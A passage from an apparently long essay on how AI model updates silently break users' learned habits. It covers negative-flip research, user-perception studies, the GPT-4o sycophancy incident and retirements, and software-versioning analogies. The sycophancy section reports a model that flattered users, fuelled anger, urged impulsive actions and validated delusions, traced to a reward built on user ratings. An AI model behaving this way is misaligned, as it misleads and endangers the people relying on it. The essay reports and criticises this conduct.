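| Tasks right, out of 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Tasks right among the 800 the user does not check | 800 | 720 |
| Tasks right among the 200 the user checks | 0 | 180 |
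| Errors the user catches | 200 | 20 |
| Errors nobody notices | 0 | 80 |

Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the number of correct results in the finished work falls from 1,000 to 920. The user is unlikely to discover this, because errors fall from 200 to 20 among the tasks they still check. The update therefore looks like an improvement, and the user has no reason to check the other 800 tasks, which contain the 80 uncorrected errors.

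This update harms users who had learned the old version's weaknesses and relied on that knowledge to decide what to check. A user who checked nothing would benefit, because the new version makes 100 fewer errors, while one who checked everything would catch every error with either version.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure for this problem:

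compatibility = (tasks that both versions get right) ÷ (tasks that the old version gets right)

Here it is 720 ÷ 800, or 0.90. That sounds high, but the missing tenth is exactly the 80 errors that nobody notices.

The term "backward compatible" comes from software engineering, where it describes an update that older programs still work with. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with one user if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and that user trusted it. An update is *globally compatible* if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so global compatibility is the more practical aim, though few updates achieve it fully.

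### The box-sorting game

To see how an incompatible update affects people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game and hired workers to play it. Each worker decided whether each object in a series was defective, with advice from an AI partner named Marvin. The researchers set the true answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the objects themselves. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, for example every blue square.

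For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or pay for a perfect answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and buying a perfect answer earned nothing. Marvin was initially 80% accurate, so a worker who always accepted its advice would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A worker who knew the error boundary perfectly would average 3.2 cents.

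After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, in which Marvin's errors might narrow from all blue squares to only small ones. The third group's update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly before.

The compatible update raised workers' earnings. With the incompatible one, workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary. The payments help explain the loss, since one wrong acceptance cancels the earnings from four correct ones. In the worst case, where all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects that a worker has learned to accept, average earnings drop from 3.2 cents per object to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

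Workers recovered, and their earnings levelled off again before the end. But the game showed them the result after every object, while the bookkeeper might not hear about a wrong total until a customer complains.

### Training an update to keep old successes

Developers train a model by reducing its *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to correct answers. Ordinary loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

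new loss = *L* + λ × *D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss on an example, and *D* equals *L* if the old version got that example right and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Training is ordinary when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 an error on something the old version got right counts twice as much as any other error.

The researchers first measured how compatible updates are without the penalty. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die, or a borrower would default, and then trained replacements on 5,000. Every replacement performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the replacement was wrong about 60% of the hospital patients whose outcomes its predecessor had predicted correctly. But a classifier trained on only 200 examples is a weak starting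 point, so most commercial updates are probably less disruptive.

Adding the penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance at first, but performance fell more noticeably as the researchers increased λ further. When the loss is too large to justify, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an article by members of the same team, suggests explaining to users how the model has changed. In their paper, the researchers list difficulties with this. Updates may come too often for people to keep relearning, and it is often impossible to summarize the changes in a form people can understand.

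The team also tried penalties that pushed the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities. These worked less well, because the old classifier was less accurate and its confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

### How often language models lose old successes

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a *negative flip*. The example above has 80 negative flips. Some studies divide that number by the total number of tasks, which gives 8%. Others divide it by the number of tasks the old version got right, which gives 10%, or one minus the compatibility.

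The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026). The researchers had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. They kept the prompts the same and changed the model version. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other used a set of questions as a marking scheme.

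| Update | Prompt | Accuracy, 2019 queries | Accuracy, 2020 queries | Negative flips, share of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Marking scheme | 39.0% to 45.1% | 50.4% to 51.4% | 11.5% |

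The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, because accuracy fell by at least 20 points on both sets of queries. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore got nearly half of the grades wrong that its predecessor had right. The same update raised accuracy with the marking scheme, so an update's effect can depend on how a user phrases the task.

To find out why grades changed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify thousands of negative flips within the Gemini Flash family, and checked 50 of its classifications themselves. With the direct prompt, the newer model gave too much weight to one aspect of the passage in 31.3% of cases and applied the criteria too strictly in another 13.9%. These flips look much like silent reinterpretations, because the newer version applied the same criteria differently. With the marking scheme, 18.3% of the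 flips were ordinary mistakes in which the model's grade contradicted its own sound reasoning.

Some answers appear to change after an update only by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each of four small models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of these reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were noise.

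Cacioli's results suggest that users can't rely on an update to preserve a version's strengths. Of 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. These figures overstate the danger, because a score near 100% has little room to rise and the 187 exclude questions that both versions always answered correctly. The subjects that got worse also differed between model families. Llama 3.1 declined in physics, and Qwen 3 in law.

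An update can also introduce errors where the old version was confident. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* compared the old version's confidence with negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Low confidence predicted these flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks it was often little better than guessing.

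### Attempts to reduce negative flips

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt with language models from a project at Apple, studied developers who fit a general model to one task by training an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. When the general model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and negative flips appear. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a test of choosing the best ending for a short passage rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong.

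MUSCLE trains the new adapter for another round, with both versions as teachers. This training pulls the adapter towards the new version wherever it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old version wherever it doesn't.

| Update | Task | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
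| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Passage endings | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School mathematics | 48.18% | 50.68% | 5.88% | 4.17% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Passage endings | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School mathematics | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

The first row shows the best result, a 40% reduction in negative flips along with higher accuracy. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. Phi 1 solved only 3.41% of the mathematics problems, so using it as a teacher lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips. MUSCLE did not cover updates that change a model's vocabulary, such as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

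Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even repeating old mistakes has value, because users may have learned to cope with them. If the assistant always misreads dates in the same way, the bookkeeper can correct them quickly. However, Bansal and colleagues found that a new model got worse when it imitated the old one's errors as well as its successes. Consistent mistakes are probably worth keeping only where the new model would be wrong anyway, and Echterhoff and colleagues mostly defend them on that ground.

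When developers add categories to an image classifier, it tends to separate the old ones less clearly. To counter this, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, give the new categories a bonus during training and remove it afterwards. The old categories have to outscore the new ones despite the bonus, so the classifier learns to recognize them by a wider margin. Too large a bonus leaves it poor at recognizing the new categories. To limit this, the researchers also train it to imitate the old classifier's correct answers and those of a separate new classifier trained without the bonus.

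On one standard collection of photographs, this cut negative flips from 14.04% to 9.26% and slightly lowered the overall error rate. On a larger collection, the variant with the fewest flips cut them from 9.15% to 6.02%, but the overall error rate rose from 32.88% to 34.12%. A second variant prevented almost as many flips without that increase in errors.

Other methods give up some flexibility. *No Universal Signal* tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repairs some negative flips but also loses some of the new version's improvements, and it produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples the paper discusses. The provider would also have to keep both versions running. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of flips when a system's search component changes, describes a cheaper idea from earlier work, which is to blend the old and new versions'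 weights.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers a narrower kind of update, in which a model that answers questions about images learns to decline those it can't answer. Its method, ReFrain, either keeps the existing model's answer or replaces it with a refusal. The developer sets the threshold for refusing so that few correct answers are lost. When the model refuses a question it would have answered correctly, the user loses that answer but can see the refusal.

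Nearly all these methods depend on a set of examples with known correct answers, which private conventions lack.

### Whether people notice a different model

None of the training methods covered here removes negative flips entirely, so a user's safety also depends on noticing that something has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether users notice, using two face-recognition models that Microsoft released in 2017 and 2021. The task came from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where users try to identify people in American Civil War photographs.

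In an online experiment, 252 people completed eight trials each. In every trial, they saw a portrait and looked for the same person in a ranked list of possible matches, produced by one of two models chosen at random. After every trial except the first, they said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous trial.

In the researchers' own tests, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%. The newer model returned about 20 results per portrait on average and the older one 378, and participants could see these numbers when they compared trials.

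Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, 56.98% said so. When it hadn't, only 38.38% recognized that it was the same, and the other 61.62% reported a change. Since participants reported a change at least as often when there was none, the 56.98% isn't evidence that they could detect one.

Mohanty and colleagues expected people to judge the models by the number of results and by speed, which the researchers varied with artificial delays. Neither had a significant effect. People relied on how accurate each model had seemed, which depended heavily on whether they thought they had found a match. The researchers report the direction of the statistical effect inconsistently, but in their discussion they treat a larger gap in apparent accuracy as a reason for calling the models different.

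People responded to the better model without recognizing it. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model's accuracy at 33.62 on average and the older one's at 18.32. With the newer model, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search and were more willing to declare a match. They found 62.64% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56.05% in the older model's. About a fifth of the matches they declared were wrong with either model.

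The researchers call this a minimal improvement in what people and the model achieved together. That may understate the improvement, because the percentages cover only matches that were already in the results, and the newer model returned more of them. Still, a much more accurate model did not make people's own judgements more precise. Believing that the model had changed also had almost no effect on how people worked, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

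For the second study, ten regular users of the website kept diaries for two weeks and investigated ten photographs each. They knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but the researchers did not tell them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some liked the new model's short lists, while others enjoyed searching through hundreds of faces for an unexpected match.

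Their explanations of the difference conflicted. One participant thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, and another thought the old one used more features. Two suspected that the old model took soldiers' caps into account. One believed that the new model read words tagged on the photographs. Another wrote of the old model, "I felt this model was slower as it produced far more results", although both took the same time. A mistaken theory of this kind can be worse than none, because it can lead a user to check the wrong things.

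### From classifiers and face search to assistants

The general mechanism should apply to assistants. If people check only some answers and an update moves the errors, some errors will appear in answers nobody checks, whichever model is involved. The practical damage is much harder to estimate from these studies.

In the box-sorting game, the error boundary was a simple rule about colour and shape. An assistant's errors are less regular, and no user knows them as exactly as the example of 1,000 tasks assumes. Users already miss some errors before the update, so it harms them less than in the example. But they will also take longer to learn the new boundary, because they often discover an assistant's mistakes late or not at all.

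The face-search experiment may underestimate what users of assistants notice. Its participants had only a few minutes with each model, whereas someone who has used an assistant for a year may recognize its tone and habits. On the other hand, participants were asked after almost every trial whether the model had changed, and the bookkeeper gets no such prompt. A change of tone also gives users little information about where the new errors are. The diary-keepers knew which model they were using and still disagreed about its strengths, so users told about an update would probably not know what to check unless they tested the new version on their own tasks.

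The compatibility score also gives equal weight to every task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A new version that misspells 80 names gets the same score as one that deletes 80 folders. A provider could give serious errors more weight, but it would first have to know which errors users have stopped checking for.

Private conventions add a further difficulty because no default suits every user. If an update makes the assistant treat "can you deploy this?" as an order, it's a negative flip for a programmer who means it as a question and an improvement for one who means it as an order. Unless the model has some record of what each programmer means, an update is compatible for everyone only if it leaves the default unchanged.

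## What users reported when familiar models were changed or withdrawn

Most public comments about model changes concern a few incidents since 2023 in which companies altered or withdrew a model that many people had used for months. The complaints show what users missed and how little warning they sometimes had. They are weaker evidence about private conventions, because users in these incidents knew or soon noticed that something had changed. When an updated model interprets a user's convention differently without saying so, the user may not notice and so may never report it.

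### Replika, 2023

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion with its own name and personality. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed the erotic role-play that many paying users had come to expect. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users saw the abrupt change as equivalent to their companion's death. Users expressed grief and betrayal, and treated the change as an ethical matter rather than an ordinary product update. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

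Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down entirely. Jaime Banks found that its users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, which made sense to those who thought of it as something they could move.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year without changing its name. When OpenAI announced one of these updates in August 2024, it told users that people tended to prefer the new version, but it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

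The update of April 25, 2025 made the model much more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's release note had mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

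OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

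This incident comes closer to a silent break than the later ones. A user who had learned that the assistant praised only sound plans might have treated its praise as a sign to go ahead. For a few days that praise was a much less reliable sign, and a user who enjoyed it had little reason to give it a thumbs-down.

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and promised to explain even subtle changes in future, including their known limitations. About a month later, it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI's release notes record the withdrawal but have no entry for the snapshot's release less than a week earlier.

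### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no transition period when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the release note, which listed eight older models for retirement, including GPT-4o. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their old conversations opened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers kept access to the older models through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

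GPT-5 also introduced a router that chose a model for each request. This spared people a confusing menu, but Willison thought it made replies much less predictable for experienced users. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, suggested adding a phrase such as "think harder" to improve the chance of reaching the stronger reasoning model. Such a habit depends on the router as well as the model. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to reasoning automatically, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers who had relied on a phrase to trigger the switch then had to select reasoning themselves.

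Some of the complaints about GPT-5 were practical. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users with broken workflows and others who suspected the router was sending them to cheaper, weaker models. A Reddit user quoted by Willison had relied on GPT-4o for creative work and long role-play, and said GPT-5 affected "my ability to work and create the way I'm used to". Other people felt they had lost someone. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

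OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their workflows.

A user who chose GPT-4o could still get an answer from a different model. In October 2025 OpenAI explained that its router would send conversations showing signs such as acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model that doesn't reason before replying, like GPT-4o. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be switched away from it when they most wanted it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but a person in distress may not think to ask.

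Anthropic's users have mourned models too. On August 2, 2025, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3. Anthropic had announced in May that it would withdraw three Claude 3 models and shut them off two months later, so these users had time to prepare. Advance notice gives people time to rebuild a workflow, but those who are fond of a model still lose it.

### The retirement of GPT-4o and the models that followed

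On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had previously restored GPT-4o because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models. According to OpenAI, newer models now had warmer personalities and more settings for tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

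That 0.1% could still be about 100,000 people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The figure may also understate GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, the share among subscribers was higher.

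Users who objected described GPT-5.2 as cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Some used the API to build their own versions. They may soon lose this option, since Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API on January 14, 2027.

OpenAI has continued to retire models at short intervals. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported GPT-5.5's retirement from ChatGPT, and Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives the retirement date for GPT-5.6. For these two models, the notice period in the table starts at the earliest report cited here, so users may have had slightly more notice.

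| Model | Announced or reported | Retirement date in ChatGPT | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 29, 2026 | February 13 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | March 3 | June 12 | 101 |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28 | June 26 | 29 |
| o3 | May 28 | August 26 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | September 17 | October 14 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 | November 24 | December 23 | 29 |

A long notice period does not help users who never see the notice. GPT-5.2 had the longest notice period in the table, yet the product designer who posted *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* on OpenAI's forum learned of the retirement afterwards, from another user. The designer argued that OpenAI should have put a warning in the model menu or in existing conversations, and that even 24 hours' warning there would have made a major difference.

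OpenAI's own pages could also have misled users who checked them. On its help page for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told subscribers it would keep GPT-5.2 Thinking for 90 days after the launch of GPT-5.5 Thinking. Quartz (2026) dates that launch to April, so GPT-5.2 Thinking should have remained available until at least the end of June, but it disappeared on June 12.

The coming retirement of GPT-5.6 has prompted similar protests. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that the model's fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior and call the change painful. GPT-5.6 had been available for only about five months, so people can become attached to a model fairly quickly.

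OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs, where many users keep their saved instructions, and to offer a way to move these GPTs to plugins. It advises people to review the GPTs they rely on and to test the plugins after the move.

### What people posted under #Keep4o

To study the August 2025 protest, Lai collected English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. Removing advertisements and duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories and marked each post with every category that applied. Their markings agreed closely.

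About 13% of the posts (192) mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% (402) expressed attachment to it as a companion. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. 59% of all posts fit none of the ten categories.

Some users said they had studied GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to prompt it, and built their routines around the results, which is the kind of learning that produces private conventions. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as "a huge blow to business". Users also said that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for complex work.

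Other users believed that only GPT-4o could be the companion they knew. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote of their companion. For someone who believes this, instructions that reproduced Rui's manner on GPT-5 would not bring Rui back. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and suggests that this belief helps explain why people focused on getting OpenAI to reverse its decision.

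Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model was linked to protest about users' rights. Software searched each post for phrases about lost choice and scored the post from 0 (no such phrases) to 3 (words such as "forced" or "imposed"). It searched separately for language about rights and about grief or betrayal.

Posts that mentioned lost choice were nearly twice as likely to mention rights (27.7% against 14.9%). They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The link with rights came mostly from the strongest language:

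| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share that mentioned rights |
|---|---|---|
| None or indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

The last row is 16 posts out of 31, and Lai treats the jump as suggestive only. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to talking about rights, so the link may partly reflect a way of speaking. Accounts averaged nearly four posts each, so a few active people could have had a large influence on such a small group. The study supports a link between losing a choice and talking about rights, but it can't show that one caused the other.

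### Reactions to different companies' releases

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a much wider range of opinion than a hashtag created to save GPT-4o, which attracts people who want the model back. The study uses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI systems, dating from October 2022 to December 2025.

The researchers used language models to classify each post by the AI models it mentioned, its tone (positive, neutral or negative) and its topic. They compared equal periods before and after each release, using only posts that mentioned a single model. They also checked samples by hand. In one sample, the language models identified 83% of the mentions exactly, and their judgements of tone agreed fairly well with those of human readers.

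| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) | What people discussed more afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, faults, Grok's personality |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Removed features, worse or inconsistent results |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime, failed access |

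Only the GPT-5 results clearly resemble broken conventions. People wrote about disrupted writing and coding, lost continuity in memory, and changes in how the model interacted with them. The reaction to DeepSeek R1 was worse, but for a different reason. Posts about it rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 afterwards, and many came from new users who couldn't get the service to work. These users had not yet formed habits with R1 that could be disrupted, so a rise in negative posts is a poor measure of broken conventions.

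The release of Claude 4 shows that a new model doesn't have to upset users. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available at the same time, and many of the positive posts were about using it. Some users may still have lost habits formed with the previous model, but a general rise in enthusiasm would hide their complaints. Later that year, negative posts rose 6.4 points with the release of Claude 4.1.

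Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as a partial recovery because complaints about removed features and reliability fell after its release. But they compared those complaints with an earlier period that included the anger over GPT-5. Complaints might have fallen anyway as people adjusted, and OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o for subscribers. The study can't separate these effects from those of the new model itself.

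Reddit's AI communities probably have a higher share of enthusiasts and technically skilled people than the general public. OpenAI accounts for 68% of the posts collected, so the study provides much less evidence about some of the other companies.

### Broken habits and grief

The same update can break a working habit and cause grief for a model, but these are different losses. If GPT-5 had responded to every request exactly as GPT-4o did, a consultant with a saved report prompt would have lost nothing, but the person who wrote about Rui might still have grieved, because for them the companion was GPT-4o itself.

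The two can also overlap. People use more distinctive phrasing when they seek emotional support, and some of those phrases may be private conventions. If "grey day" reliably brought short sentences and a suggestion to ring a friend, a user who writes that the new model has "lost its soul" may mean that it responds differently to that phrase. Readers can't tell this from a post that mentions only the lost soul.

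Neither study shows how common broken conventions are. Lai's 381 accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 700 million a week by August 2025. Users who were content or indifferent had little reason to post, and the people who did post may have exaggerated. Others may have lost a useful convention and changed their wording without telling anyone.

Public posts also rarely show that the meaning of a phrase changed. Showing this would require the user's exact words, the context, and several replies from each version. Without these, a complaint that GPT-5 "doesn't understand me" could reflect a change in meaning or just disappointment at losing GPT-4o. Users can also be wrong about whether a model changed. In the face-search experiment described earlier, most participants reported a change of model even when there had been none.

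The dangerous cases are the least likely to appear in the posts. People can protest when a model disappears from a menu, but someone who finds files missing months later may blame themselves and never connect the loss with an update.

### Conventions that ought to break

A provider should not preserve every private convention. Suppose a user believes the neighbours are watching them. Each evening the user describes what they have noticed and asks, "I'm right, aren't I?" The old version always agrees, and the user relies on that answer. A safer version would respond kindly without confirming the belief, which would break the convention and disappoint the user.

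Days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Platformer cites a *New York Times* report about a man who became briefly convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the exchange thought he appeared to be having a manic episode. Quartz reports that some people who petitioned for GPT-4o called it a best friend or a mirror because it often validated their choices.

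OpenAI has since deliberately made some changes of the kind that disappointed these users. In October 2025 it added guidance to its Model Spec that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It also decided that ChatGPT should no longer directly answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but help the person think them through.

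None of this justifies making the change without warning. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with such questions, but pointed out that people who already rely on it for life advice could feel its sudden absence as a loss. OpenAI is trying to protect the people who depend most on the old behaviour, and an unexplained change of manner could hurt them most. Platformer argues that companies should give users at least several months to move between models, unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm.

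Months of notice would also be too long for some lesser harms. OpenAI was right to withdraw the April 2025 update within days, because each extra day exposed more people to a model that encouraged impulsive decisions. But a company can explain a change when it makes it, without delaying it. It could tell users in a short message that the assistant will now be less ready to agree with them, and why.

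Advance notice can also help people avoid a change that is meant to protect them. After learning in January 2026 that GPT-4o would be withdrawn, some users built their own versions through the API, and these might lack the safeguards that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT. This is a reason to offer help along with the warning, but only a weak reason to withhold the warning, since users will notice that a favourite model has gone and can look for a substitute then.

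Companies also withdraw models for reasons other than safety. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited low usage and the improvements in newer models, and in the same announcement promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". Retiring a whole model ends harmless habits as well as harmful ones. People who used GPT-4o to brainstorm stories lost it along with those who wanted constant agreement.

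OpenAI has practical reasons to retire old models. Doing so lets it concentrate on the models most people use. Some models are also expensive to run. Altman said GPT-4.5 "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Users can also miss improvements by staying with an old model. Willison notes that many missed a year of improvements because they had stayed with GPT-4o, the default.

These reasons justify retiring models eventually, but they don't require doing it abruptly. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API after removing it from ChatGPT, so it could still run the model. Supporting it in ChatGPT would have required further testing with new features and safeguards, which is real work for a model that few people chose. For most working habits, a period with both models available would be enough, because users could try their usual requests on both and compare the results.

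## What software compatibility practice offers, and where it stops

Software engineers have long had to change programs that other people rely on, and have developed several ways to limit the damage. Some of these also work for AI models, but others depend on something a model lacks, such as a complete list of what it is supposed to do.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright formulated Hyrum's law while replacing low-level parts of Google's software. He observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

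In the programming language Go, maps store pairs such as names and phone numbers. Go's designers never promised that the pairs would be listed in any particular order, but programmers wrote tests that passed only if the order stayed the same. In 2012, the designers deliberately made the order unpredictable so that code relying on it would fail while its author was still working on it.

An AI provider could use the same technique for harmless details, such as varying the wording of a status report so that nobody builds software that depends on one exact sentence. But it could not reasonably have an assistant occasionally delete files instead of archiving them to keep users from relying on archiving.

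### Semantic versioning

Semantic versioning, a set of rules written by GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner, uses version numbers to show how risky an update is. In 2.4.1, for example, developers raise the first number for changes that can break other programs (a major release), the second for additions that break nothing (minor), and the third for safe bug fixes (patch). They must first declare a public interface so that people can tell which changes count as breaking.

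Releases that are supposed to be safe still break other software. In April 2020, a minor release of is-promise, a tiny JavaScript library, stopped widely used programming tools from working. In *Semantic Versioning versus Breaking Changes* (2014), Steven Raemaekers, Arie van Deursen and Joost Visser studied seven years of releases from Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. They found at least one breaking change in about a third of minor releases, the same share as for major releases.

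In a later, more encouraging study of the same store, *Breaking Bad?* (2022), Lina Ochoa and colleagues found that 83.4% of upgrades followed the rules and that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the programs using the libraries. Most of these changes were to code that none of those programs used.

Both studies covered changes to the interface, such as a deleted function, which a tool can detect automatically. Shaikh Mostafa, Rodney Rodriguez and Xiaoyin Wang (2017) looked for changes in behaviour instead. They ran the older version's tests on the newer version for 68 pairs of consecutive versions from 15 Java libraries. They found incompatible behaviour in 52 pairs, and the libraries' developers had not documented most of it. Of the changes examined in the three studies, these are the closest to those in a model update, which can change behaviour without changing the interface.

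By these rules, the move from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 looks like a minor release. Anthropic calls it "mostly drop-in" but lists four changes that can break a developer's code. A major version number would give a clearer warning. But any retraining can change behaviour that somebody relies on, so nearly every model update would be a major release, and the number would no longer help users tell risky updates from safe ones.

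### The Linux rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, follow a stricter rule: "If a change results in user programs breaking, it's a bug in the kernel." Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote this after a video driver began returning a different error code in December 2012, which disrupted PulseAudio, a program that handles sound. He was disagreeing with the driver's maintainer, who had suggested that the fault was in PulseAudio.

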